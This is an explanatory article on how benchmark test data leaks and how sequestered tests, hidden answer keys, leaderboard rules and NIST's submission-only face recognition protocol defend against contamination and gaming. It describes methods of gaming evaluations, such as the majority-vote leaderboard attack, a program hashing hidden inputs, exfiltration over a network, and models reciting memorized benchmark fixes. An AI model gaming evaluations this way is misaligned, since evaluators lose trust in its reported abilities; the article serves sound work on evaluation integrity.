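# Sequestered test data and submission-only protocols as a defense against evaluation contamination

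## How test questions leak and four ways of withholding them

Developers compare AI systems by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The score reflects ability only if the system has not been exposed to the questions beforehand. Some evaluators therefore keep their questions private, as sequestered test data. Under a submission-only protocol, the developer submits a working system and the evaluator runs it on those questions. These practices predate large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They have become more pressing because the text used to train language models includes much of the public internet, including published benchmarks.

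### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that had become standard in announcements of new models. Each of the test's 500 tasks gives the model a real bug report or feature request from one of twelve open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the request was addressed. The model has to write the change, and tests that came with the original change determine whether the model's version works. The model sees neither those tests nor the original change during the task, but both are public, and many model developers train on the repositories that contain them.

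The first signs came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description does not specify. The model's written reasoning included statements that such a parameter had perhaps been added in Django 4.1 or 4.2, and that hidden tests would check the new behavior.

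OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 was given the task's identifier, description, reference fix and tests, and had fifteen turns to draw out details. A judge model graded each reply for new task-specific information, and for the worst cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. All three models reproduced the reference fix or word-for-word details for some tasks. Gemini recited a task's description and fix from its identifier alone, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment from the altered code verbatim.

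These examples prove exposure, but they don't show how much of a score came from it. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated this by disguising the test. They reworded the problem statements, renamed files and functions consistently, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the bug without changing its behavior. Four models' scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points. Because the disguise might simply have made the code harder to read, they also applied it to tasks newer than the models. The models took more steps on these tasks but solved as many as they did without the disguise, which suggests that familiarity was the main source of the loss on the older test.

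OpenAI also had engineers audit 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently, and they found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions, for instance by calling a function by a name that the task description never gave. Leakage gives a larger advantage on such tasks, because a model that has memorized the original fix will use the required name.

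### Contamination, overfitting and gaming

*Contamination* means that test questions or answers reach a system before the test, for example through its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an extreme case. Given one problem from the programming benchmark HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered it and then wrote the next four problems in the test's order, with their reference solutions and a misspelling ("examble") from the original.

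*Overfitting to the test* means adapting a system to a particular test, so that its score rises more than its ability on new material. This can happen even if no questions leak. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and developers whose models take part collect some of those prompts and votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Because ArenaHard resembles the training data so closely, this result does not show that the model's general quality doubled.

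*Gaming* is raising a score in ways the test was not designed to reward. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta entered in Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models, under a policy that let selected companies publish only the scores they liked. Even if all 27 variants were equally good, chance would make some score higher than others. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the best score would on average be about two standard errors above the true value. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same site, but that does not affect this calculation.

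The remedies also differ. A developer can delete every leaked question from its training data and still publish the best of 27 scores, and a cap on entries doesn't prevent a model from memorizing the answers. The literature uses these terms more loosely. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) extends "contamination" to training examples that match a test question in meaning, and even to examples from the same distribution as the test. The narrower sense is more useful for judging secrecy, because an evaluator can withhold its own questions but not everything that resembles them.

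### How much leaked questions raise scores

The developers of early language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 looked for leaks by searching their training text for word sequences that also occurred in benchmarks. As developers disclosed less about their training, outsiders increasingly had to infer leaks from a model's behavior. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, compared how well 31 models predicted the exact wording of problems from two mathematics collections, GSM8K and MATH, with how well they predicted paraphrases. A model that has seen the original problems should predict them noticeably better than the paraphrases, whereas one that has learned mathematics in general should predict both about equally well. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly continued the text at every sampled point in 223 GSM8K training problems and 25 MATH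 test problems.

Xu and colleagues showed that the word-matching measure can miss contamination. It did not detect that Aquila2-34B had accidentally trained on the entire GSM8K test set, because the model had learned the answers in a different format. This kind of inference cannot establish that a model is uncontaminated or measure how much contamination inflated its score.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by training language models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem MATH test set. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the researchers trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies. Scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models up to about ten copies, then jumped to the ceiling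 at around 100.

When Schaeffer and colleagues kept the numbers in a problem and changed the wording, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the contaminated models did no better than clean ones, which solved almost nothing. The contaminated models' higher scores on the original problems therefore did not reflect mathematical ability. Scores also fell when the output was made more random. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance is involved in picking each word, from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, against about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. A memorized solution works only if the model reproduces it exactly from start to finish.

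A finer measure shows an effect at much lower doses. Cross-entropy loss records how poorly a model predicts the reference solutions, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted it with the formula

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)),

where C is the computation spent on training, R the number of test-set copies, and E(R) the floor that remains however much computation a developer adds. Without contamination the floor was 3.594, and with 316 copies it was 0.0347. Even one copy took almost all the models below the clean floor. If the formula holds indefinitely, which is a large assumption, no amount of honest training could match that single copy on this measure.

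The figures do not carry over directly to the leading models. For the largest model in the experiment, 100 copies amount to about 2 percent of all its training text, far more than a stray leak would contribute to a corpus of trillions of words. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The small models also had almost no real mathematical ability, so the experiment cannot show how memory and skill combine in a model that has both.

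The evidence on models in actual use comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which tested four publicly released base models (models before the final training that turns them into assistants) on 20 benchmarks. It let each model keep writing after its answer and counted a leak only if the model reproduced another question with its options or context and the reference answer, none of which were in the input. It then recomputed the scores with every leaked question marked wrong.

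| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but its true rank is uncertain because the recomputation assumes that the model could have solved none of the leaked questions unaided. On HumanEval, this assumption lowers its score from 100 to 3.66, which probably understates its programming ability. Recomputed scores can also be too high, because the count of leaked questions misses any that a model benefited from seeing but cannot recite.

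### Four arrangements

An evaluator who wants to prevent leaks, rather than detect them afterwards, has to decide who sees the test inputs, who sees the correct answers and who runs the system. Evaluators use four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sees the inputs | Who sees the answers | Who runs the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software submission | Evaluator only | Evaluator only | Evaluator |
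| Withheld answers | Evaluator and participants | Evaluator only | Participants |
| Fresh questions | Evaluator and participants, once the round opens | Nobody until systems have entered, then the evaluator | Usually participants |
| Remote querying | Evaluator, and the developer whose servers receive them | Evaluator only | Developer |

*Software submission* is the strict sense of "submission-only". Participants hand over a working system, and the evaluator runs it on sequestered data that they cannot see before, during or after the test. In principle this prevents contamination and lets the evaluator use the same questions for years, provided the material was never public and the system cannot send anything out while it runs. Locking away a copy of SWE-bench Verified would have achieved nothing, because the fixes were already on the internet. Overfitting is harder but still possible for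 a participant who enters repeatedly and learns from the scores alone. Because the evaluator handles every entry, it can also limit entries or publish all the results, but it has to make that a rule. The developer must hand over a system that may be its most valuable asset, unless a technical safeguard such as a secure enclave (hardware that encrypts its contents against the machine's operator) protects it.

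Under *withheld answers*, participants receive the test inputs, run their own systems and send back the outputs. They don't have to hand over their technology, and the evaluator needs no large computers. Xu and colleagues distinguish a leak of inputs alone from a leak of inputs together with answers, and withholding answers prevents only the second kind. A participant can still study the questions, adapt a system to them, or have people work out the answers by hand. The evaluator can counter this only with rules and short deadlines.

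With *fresh questions*, the evaluator writes new questions for each round and determines the answers only after systems have entered. Nobody can leak an answer that does not exist yet, so contamination is impossible for that round, and tuning on last year's questions teaches a system at most their style. The protection ends when the round is over and its questions become public. People then have to write and grade new ones, which may not be equally hard. New questions also don't prevent gaming. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write new prompts all the time, and the 27 variants were entered there.

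Outsiders ordinarily test proprietary language models by *remote querying*. The evaluator sends questions over the internet to a model on its developer's servers and scores the responses. The evaluator keeps the correct answers private, but the developer receives every question on the first run. Xu and colleagues warned in 2024 that a provider could use such questions for further training, so protection against contamination then depends on the developer's promise not to do so. The evaluator also has to trust that it is testing the right model. Singh and colleagues point out that nothing guaranteed that a version ranked on Chatbot Arena was the one customers could use.

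### Similar material and faulty tests

None of the four arrangements keeps a developer from training on material that resembles the test, and such training can raise scores a good deal. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5 percent of these duplicates.

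They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the half the model had never seen in any form. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate that Spiesberger and colleagues estimate for real training data, scores on unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. The gain would therefore have looked like progress even on a sequestered half of MuSR. It is harder to tell whether it was progress. Scores on a related benchmark of detective puzzles did not change, but Olmo 3 performs close to chance there, so that benchmark was unlikely to reveal a wider improvement. On programming exercises, the gain on unseen questions was smaller, about 7 points.

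This result seems to conflict with the collapse that Schaeffer and colleagues saw on reworded problems. The most likely explanation is the difference in models. Olmo 3, with 7 billion parameters, already had some ability to reason and could learn a method from the duplicates, while the much smaller models in the Schaeffer study could only memorize text.

Secrecy also does not make a test valid. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which its probing had found fewer leaks and no complete recitation of a fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that recommendation. Of the 731 public tasks, an automated review with a human check judged 200 to be broken, and a panel of engineers judged 249 to be broken. Some rejected correct work, and others let incomplete work pass. OpenAI could find these faults because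 it could read the tasks and their tests. Participants in a sequestered test cannot do this, so the evaluator has to find its mistakes alone.

For decades, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested commercial and academic systems while hiding the questions or the answers from their makers. Developers submit their software for face recognition tests, while NIST withholds the answers for speaker recognition and uses new questions for text retrieval.

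## What machine learning contests showed about hidden answers

In most machine learning contests, the organizers release the questions but keep the answers secret. They score each submission against the secret answers and report the result, and participants can then change their systems and try again. Kaggle, a website that has hosted more than a thousand contests, has published its records of these scores, which are the best evidence of how long a secret answer key stays useful when people are repeatedly scored against it.

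### What a score gives away

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A participant can submit any list of answers, then change one answer and submit again. If the score goes up, the new answer is correct, and if it goes down, the old one was. Repeating this for each question recovers the entire key in about 1,000 submissions, without the participant reading any of the questions.

Much less leaks if participants choose their entries without looking at earlier scores. Take a participant who fixes k systems in advance and a test of n independent items. A system's true accuracy is the share it would get right in an unlimited supply of similar items. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, one system's score misses its true accuracy by more than ε with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). The probability that at least one of the k scores misses by that much is at most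 k times as large. Setting 2k·exp(−2ε²n) equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, no score is off by more than ε. For 1,000 items and δ = 0.05, this bound is 4.3 percentage points for a single system, 6.4 points for 100 systems and 8.0 points for 10,000. The number of systems, k, appears only inside the logarithm, so the bound grows very slowly as more entries are added, provided they are fixed in advance.

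The calculation does not hold for adaptive submission, where a participant chooses or changes an entry based on earlier scores. Those scores depend on the answer key, so the new entry does too, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it.

### An attack that needs no skill

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) described how a participant could exploit the scores a contest reports. The participant submits many entries, each with random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions. On 1,000 questions, these entries score 50 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. An entry that scores 52 percent agrees with the key slightly more often than chance. One that scores 48 percent is just as useful, because flipping all its answers turns it into a 52 percent entry. The participant flips every entry that scored below half, takes a majority vote on each question, and submits the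 result.

The gain is easy to work out. A random entry's score has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, and a normally distributed quantity lies on average about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean. After flipping, each entry is therefore right on any given question with probability of about 1/2 + 0.4/√n, or 51.3 percent when n is 1,000. Among k votes on a question, the expected number of correct ones exceeds half by 0.4k/√n, while the standard deviation of that number is about 0.5√k. Dividing the first by the second gives the expected accuracy of the majority vote:

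Φ(0.8·√(k/n)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table compares this with simply keeping the best of the random entries.

| Submissions (1,000 questions) | Expected score of the best single entry | Expected score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 52% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% |

Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring entries instead of flipping them, which leaves half as many votes and lowers the last two figures to about 57 and 71 percent. The true accuracy remains 50 percent in both versions. In their simulation, they used 4,000 of 12,000 answers for the public score. The attack kept raising that score, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed at the level of guessing.

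### When the inputs are hidden too

The attack requires a participant to set the answer to each question separately and combine answers to the same question across submissions. A participant who uploads lists of answers can do this without knowing what the questions are. When participants submit software instead, the system produces its answers from the inputs, and its developer cannot change the answer to question 17 alone without knowing what question 17 is. An ordinary participant can then only enter several whole systems and keep the one that scores best. With 1,000 worthless entries, this yields a score of 55 percent, compared with 79 percent for the attack.

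The attack is still possible when the inputs are hidden. A dishonest developer could submit a program that computes a random-looking yes or no from the exact contents of each input, using a different formula in every entry. The final program would flip the answers of some formulas and combine them all by majority vote, without the developer ever having to see a question. An evaluator could stop this by inspecting the code, altering the inputs imperceptibly between runs, or allowing few entries.

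A milder version can happen without dishonesty, when a developer tries many small changes and combines the ones that seemed to help. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using 10,000 training records and 10,000 test records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. The simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the test set was over 63 percent, although no classifier could truly do better than 50. The analyst had in effect consulted the test set once for each attribute, without ever setting an individual answer.

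### Limits, rounding and separate final tests

The simplest defense is to limit submissions. On 1,000 questions, about 25 entries can raise the majority vote to 55 percent, so an organizer who wants to keep the gain below five points must allow fewer. NIST, for example, lets a developer submit face recognition software only once every four months. A limit does not work if participants can open extra accounts.

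Rounding the scores offers limited protection. It hides most of the changes that come from altering a single answer, but the scores of random entries differ by much more than that. Blum and Hardt proved that their attack still works if the reported scores are accurate only to within 1/√n, where n is the number of test questions. For 1,000 questions, that is 3.2 percentage points. A leaderboard rounded more coarsely than that could hardly separate the leading entries. Kaggle at the time rounded to five decimal places, which offered no protection.

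Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it clearly beats the participant's previous best. The organizer chooses a step size, say one percentage point. If the best reported score is 80 percent and a new entry scores 80.6, the participant sees 80 again. If the entry scores 81.4, the participant sees 81. This hides the small differences between entries that the majority vote needs. With one-point steps, the organizer can report at most about 100 improvements. So few sequences of feedback are possible that the bound for systems fixed in advance can cover every system a participant might arrive at. The leaderboard's largest error then grows only with the cube root of log(kn)/n, whereas the error of an ordinary leaderboard under the attack grows with √(k/n).

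*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the Ladder needs a million test items to guarantee an error of one point, although it may do better than its guarantee. The same paper points out that a participant can defeat the rule by using a new account for each submission, since a new account has no previous best to beat. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that uses the improvements the Ladder reports. The attacker notes which variable produced the latest jump in the score, keeps it and looks for the next one. On shuffled data, all ten variables found this way matched the public answers only by chance.

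Dwork and colleagues proposed a different method, the reusable holdout, for evaluators who have both the training data and a hidden test set (the "holdout"). Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a system's accuracy on the two sets. If the difference is below a threshold with random noise added, it returns the training accuracy, so the participant learns only that the two figures are close. If the difference is larger, it returns the test accuracy with noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. A participant who does not overfit uses almost none of the budget, and the number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the size of the test set.

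In the experiment with random attributes, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and reported accuracy to within about four percentage points. But it is proven to work for only a small number of overfitted queries. The simpler of the two formulas allows τ²n of them, where τ is the tolerated error and n is the number of test items. With 10,000 items and a tolerance of one point, it allows one. Hardt (2015) explained in *The reusable holdout* that the number of uses can grow roughly with the square of the test set's size, but this advantage appears only with very large sets. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment used looser settings than the proof requires.

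Kaggle relies mainly on a separate final test. It mixes two groups of questions and gives participants all the inputs without saying which group each belongs to. During the contest it reports scores only on the public group, but it ranks the winners by their scores on the private group, so attacking the public leaderboard does not improve a participant's final rank. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017), which studies how participants could extract answers from reported scores, likewise recommends ranking them only on items for which organizers have never reported accuracy. The private questions can be used this way only once, so the next contest needs new ones after the final scores come out.

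### Baidu's 200 submissions

The best-known breach of a submission limit occurred in the ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The organizers kept the answers on a test server and allowed two submissions a week. According to an ImageNet statement (2015), a team from the Chinese company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 2014 and May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The organizers said the team's results were not directly comparable with those of other teams and asked it not to take part for 12 months.

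The margins were small. The Register (2015) reported error rates of 4.58 percent for Baidu, 4.8 percent for Google and 4.94 percent for Microsoft. The test had 100,000 photographs, so the standard error of each score is about 0.07 points. If Baidu's 200 entries had been equally good and made independent errors, the best score would have exceeded the entries' true accuracy by about 0.18 points on average, which is most of Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. However, the roughly 48 entries that the rules permitted over the same period would already have given 0.15 points. The team probably gained more from the other advantage the organizers named, which was being able to use the test data to decide which methods to develop further.

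*A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* quotes the Baidu team's defense that the limit applied to each person and that the team's paper had five authors. That reading would have allowed 200 submissions in 24 weeks, but not 40 in five days. Baidu did not uphold the defense. The South China Morning Post reported that the company found a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and that it had dismissed a member of the team. The organizers could check compliance only by matching accounts to people, and the limit had gone unenforced for more than five months.

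### How much overfitting Kaggle contests produced

Researchers long assumed that ordinary participants, too, were making test sets less reliable by using them repeatedly. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by Dwork's group, cited as clear evidence the fact that final scores on Kaggle were often worse than public ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) tested the assumption on 120 Kaggle contests. Kaggle normally divides its test questions at random into a public group and a final group, so the two should be equally difficult. If entries score systematically higher on the public group, participants have probably adapted to it.

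They found little of this. In the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within two points, and either score was equally likely to be higher. Five contests had larger gaps, but each had an obvious defect. One did not divide its items at random, three had a public or private set of only 90 to 209 items, and one drew its roughly 4,000 items from the brain recordings of just seven people. The contest with the most entries, 35,247, showed almost no gap even among the top tenth of entries.

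Some overfitting did occur. In many contests, the gaps were larger than chance would produce. They were largest among the top-scoring entries and smallest among each team's first entry, as one would expect if repeated submission was the cause. But in the large contests that Roelofs and colleagues examined most closely, the effect was about one point at most. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set. They also warn against reading too much into rank changes between the public and final leaderboards, because many contestants have nearly equal scores and a little noise can reorder them.

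Roelofs and colleagues went on to question whether limits on reusing test sets make results more reliable. Their data cannot settle this because Kaggle restricted how often people could submit and awarded prizes on the private scores, which gave contestants little reason to attack the public leaderboard. The study shows that overfitting stays small under these rules, but not whether it would without them.

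### A new test set for ImageNet

ImageNet kept its test answers on a server, but it also published a separate set of 50,000 labeled photographs, which researchers used for years to compare and tune their models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new set of 10,000 photographs by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. All the models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, with the best falling from 83 to 72 percent.

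Recht and colleagues divided the drop into three parts: overfitting to the old set, a difference in difficulty between the sets, and random error from drawing a limited number of photographs. Random error could account for about one point. To separate the other two, they compared older and newer models. If researchers had been adapting their models to the old photographs, the newer models' lead over older ones should have shrunk on the new set. Instead, the best model's lead over AlexNet, the network that had started the field's rapid progress in 2012, grew from 26.4 points on the old set to 28.2 on the new one. Across all models, each point gained on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the order of the models hardly changed.

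The drop therefore came mainly from harder photographs. Recht and colleagues had asked online workers which pictures showed a given object, and recorded the share of workers who selected each picture. When they chose pictures with an average share of 73 percent, close to the original dataset's 71, accuracy fell by 11.8 points. When they chose the pictures selected most often, accuracy rose by 2.1 points. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) later found a flaw in the matching. The measured share is imprecise when only a limited number of workers judge each picture, so the chosen pictures can be harder than their measured shares suggest.

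This evidence cannot exclude overfitting that made every model lose the same number of points. A clean test, Recht and colleagues note, would have required the creators of ImageNet to split their original photographs at random and hide one half for several years. Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden half. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) accepts that the drop was largely due to difficulty, but adds that no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every model in a comparison on the test set.

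### Why the worst case rarely occurs

Part of the explanation is that most participants are trying to build a good system. Their entries draw on training data and general knowledge, and they use the score only to choose among already plausible candidates. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who look only for a clear improvement over their previous best are in effect following the Ladder rule. When they applied the Ladder to 1,785 entries from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the rankings barely changed.

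Competing models also tend to fail on the same items, which *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) identifies as a protection. Only items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect a comparison between them. If two models are each 80 percent accurate on a test of 10,000 items and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.57 points. If they differ on only 5 percent of the items, the standard error is 0.22 points, so chance affects the comparison much less.

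*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that overfitting to a test set through its scores becomes harder as the number of categories grows. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one if there are only two categories, but leaves 999 possibilities with ImageNet's 1,000.

Even automated tuning, in which a program tries many settings and keeps the one with the best score, often does no harm. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting of this kind in about 60 percent of the runs it analyzed, but the other 40 percent or so did overfit. None of these protections stops a participant who deliberately exploits the scores.

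### The best of 27 entries

Chatbot Arena has no fixed answer key to recover, but a developer that can test many variants privately and choose which score to publish can still benefit from luck, as Meta could with its 27 private variants.

For 27 equally good variants with independent, normally distributed errors, the probability that every error is below x standard errors is Φ(x)²⁷. This equals one half at x = 1.95, so there is an even chance that the highest score is at least 1.95 standard errors too high. The average excess is slightly larger, about the two standard errors mentioned earlier. With three variants it would be only 0.85 standard errors, so a cap on the number of variants reduces the excess.

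Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself by entering the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated testing 20 variants and estimated a gain of about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives 100 points for only 10 variants.

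Arena, the organization that runs the site, rejected these figures. It pointed out that the error margins of the two identical copies overlap, so their scores do not conflict. In its own simulation, luck added about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the larger figure depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the variants' scores were spread, and that it mixed luck with real differences in quality. Arena regards helping a developer find its best model as part of a benchmark's purpose.

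The operators' figure for luck alone fits the calculation above. The best of 50 equal entries should score about 2.25 standard errors too high, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5 points and a gain of about 10 points for the best of 27. The gain would be larger with fewer votes. The two identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way. If those are 95 percent intervals, the standard error was about 10 points, and the best of 27 such entries would gain about 20 points, which is more than the gap that contained four models.

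Arena also argued, correctly, that the bias disappears as visitors cast new votes after a model's release, but this takes time. If the 3,000 earlier votes still count, another 3,000 only halve the bias, and a developer announces its ranking at launch, before those votes come in. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, the site would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules that would make the site publish every score and allow perhaps three variants at a time. Arena denied favoring large companies and said any developer could test several variants if capacity allowed.

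New votes cannot correct for a developer picking the variant whose style Chatbot Arena's visitors like best. That variant's lead on the site is real and will persist, because the new votes come from the same kind of people. More votes on the same site cannot show whether the model is also better for anyone else.

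## How NIST tests face recognition on photographs vendors never see

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. Developers submit their software to NIST, which tests it on visa, border and police photographs that the developers have never seen.

### From supervised runs to delivered software

The series began with FERET, a US military program that tested research groups' methods in the 1990s. The Face Recognition Vendor Tests (FRVT) of 2000 and 2002 followed. In these early tests, participants still ran their own systems on photographs the government supplied.

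By 2006 they were delivering software instead. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006* reports that the agency received algorithms from 22 organizations in 10 countries and measured them on sequestered data. Between 2004 and 2006, a separate project, the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, had given researchers photographs for developing their methods. One of its goals was to cut error rates to a tenth of those in the 2002 test, and the sequestered test independently checked whether developers had achieved this.

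NIST ran these tests every two to four years. As the technology improved, companies asked for more frequent ones, according to the government technology magazine GCN (2018). NIST has accepted entries continuously since February 2017, a date given by the vendor Neurotechnology. In July 2023 it split the program into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which covers identity, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE), which covers tasks such as estimating age or judging image quality. The rules for taking part stayed the same, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a web page the agency has kept up to date.

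Continuous testing gives buyers recent results, but it also gives developers more scores to learn from. A developer may enter once every four months, or about 30 times in ten years.

### One submission, step by step

A developer first signs a participation agreement. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) requires someone authorized to commit the organization to sign. The organization accepts that NIST will publish all its results and identify it by name. It can withdraw without a public record only before NIST receives its software.

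The developer then adapts its program to a C++ interface that NIST publishes, a fixed set of functions that NIST's test program can call. One function takes a photograph and returns a *template*, a compact set of numbers describing the face. Another compares two templates and returns a similarity score. The developer delivers these functions as compiled libraries, so NIST can run them without reading the source code.

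Before sending the libraries, the developer runs them on a set of validation images. NIST repeats the run and checks that it gets identical templates and scores, which confirms that the software works on NIST's computers as it did on the developer's. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), all of NIST, point out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that the validation images need not resemble the photographs NIST will use. The images therefore reveal little about the test.

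The developer encrypts the package and signs it with a digital key whose fingerprint appears on the agreement. NIST rejects packages signed with any other key. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* describes a newer test on video, for which developers must follow the same steps and send a download link to the encrypted package.

NIST runs the software on its own Linux computers. It repeats the validation, measures speed, runs the full test, and writes and publishes the report. If the program crashes or is too slow, NIST stops and asks for a new version. The agency's equipment also limits what it can test. In the April 2019 edition of the results, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST dropped algorithms that needed graphics processors, the chips on which developers run most large AI models.

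Whenever a new algorithm completes the test, NIST republishes the report with everyone's results and archives the earlier reports. The main results page lists only each developer's two latest entries, even if an older one did better.

### What each rule prevents

The first reason the FAQs give for the four-month rule is "to limit the rate at which developers can tune to the test data", and the second is to save computing time. NIST's large collections also reduce how much a developer can gain from repeated entries. Suppose a program wrongly rejects 1 percent of pairs that show the same person. On 10,000 such pairs, roughly the number in NIST's visa collection, the measured error rate has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. If a developer entered 30 equally good versions over ten years, the best would look about 0.2 points better than it really was. On the million or so pairs in the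 mugshot collection that NIST adopted in 2019, the gain would be only 0.02 points.

That calculation covers only luck, but a developer can also learn from the reports, which break down errors by photograph type and population group. The US vendor Rank One did so openly after the April 2019 results. It noted better accuracy on Asian faces in the visa photographs and said improvements in its next version "should reflect better on the current NIST Wild dataset", a collection of unposed photographs. Using the reports this way is adaptive submission, though not necessarily overfitting.

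The software may not access a network, and it may use only the computer's main memory unless the interface explicitly allows something else. A program with a connection could send the test photographs to its developer, or pass difficult cases to a more powerful system or a person.

NIST does not allow the software to learn from the test photographs. Grother and colleagues justify the rule as realistic, since customers almost always use such software as delivered. The rule also stops a program from tuning itself to NIST's collection during the run, which would raise its score there without helping a customer with different photographs.

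NIST does not release sample test images, because they would let developers match the cameras, lighting and compression in its collections. Developers can still learn what kind of images to prepare for. In its FAQs, NIST directs them to public collections of similar mugshots and press photographs, and an international standard describes what visa photographs look like.

NIST requires each organization to write from its own email address and to have a substantial web presence. These checks make it harder to get around the four-month limit by inventing participants, as Baidu's team did in the ImageNet challenge.

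NIST publishes every completed result under the developer's name, so a company cannot test many variants and reveal only the best, as Meta could on Chatbot Arena. It can still try variants on its own data first, which is ordinary development.

If NIST catches a program trying to reach a network or another forbidden resource, it stops all tests for the organization that submitted the program and deletes that organization's reports. It may also disclose the violation. Vendors advertise their NIST results, so losing all of them is a much harsher penalty than losing one entry.

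In return, NIST promises to protect the software as confidential business information, to use it only for the agreed test, and not to share it without permission. NIST later used this design for a pilot in speaker recognition.

### Reading the two error rates

No single percentage can describe a face recognition program's accuracy, as NIST's Patrick Grother explained in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). The program can accept two different people as the same person, or it can fail to recognize one person in two photographs. Which happens more often depends on the threshold, the similarity score above which the system declares a match. For a threshold T:

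False match rate: FMR(T) = the share of different-person comparisons that score T or higher.

False non-match rate: FNMR(T) = the share of same-person comparisons that score below T.

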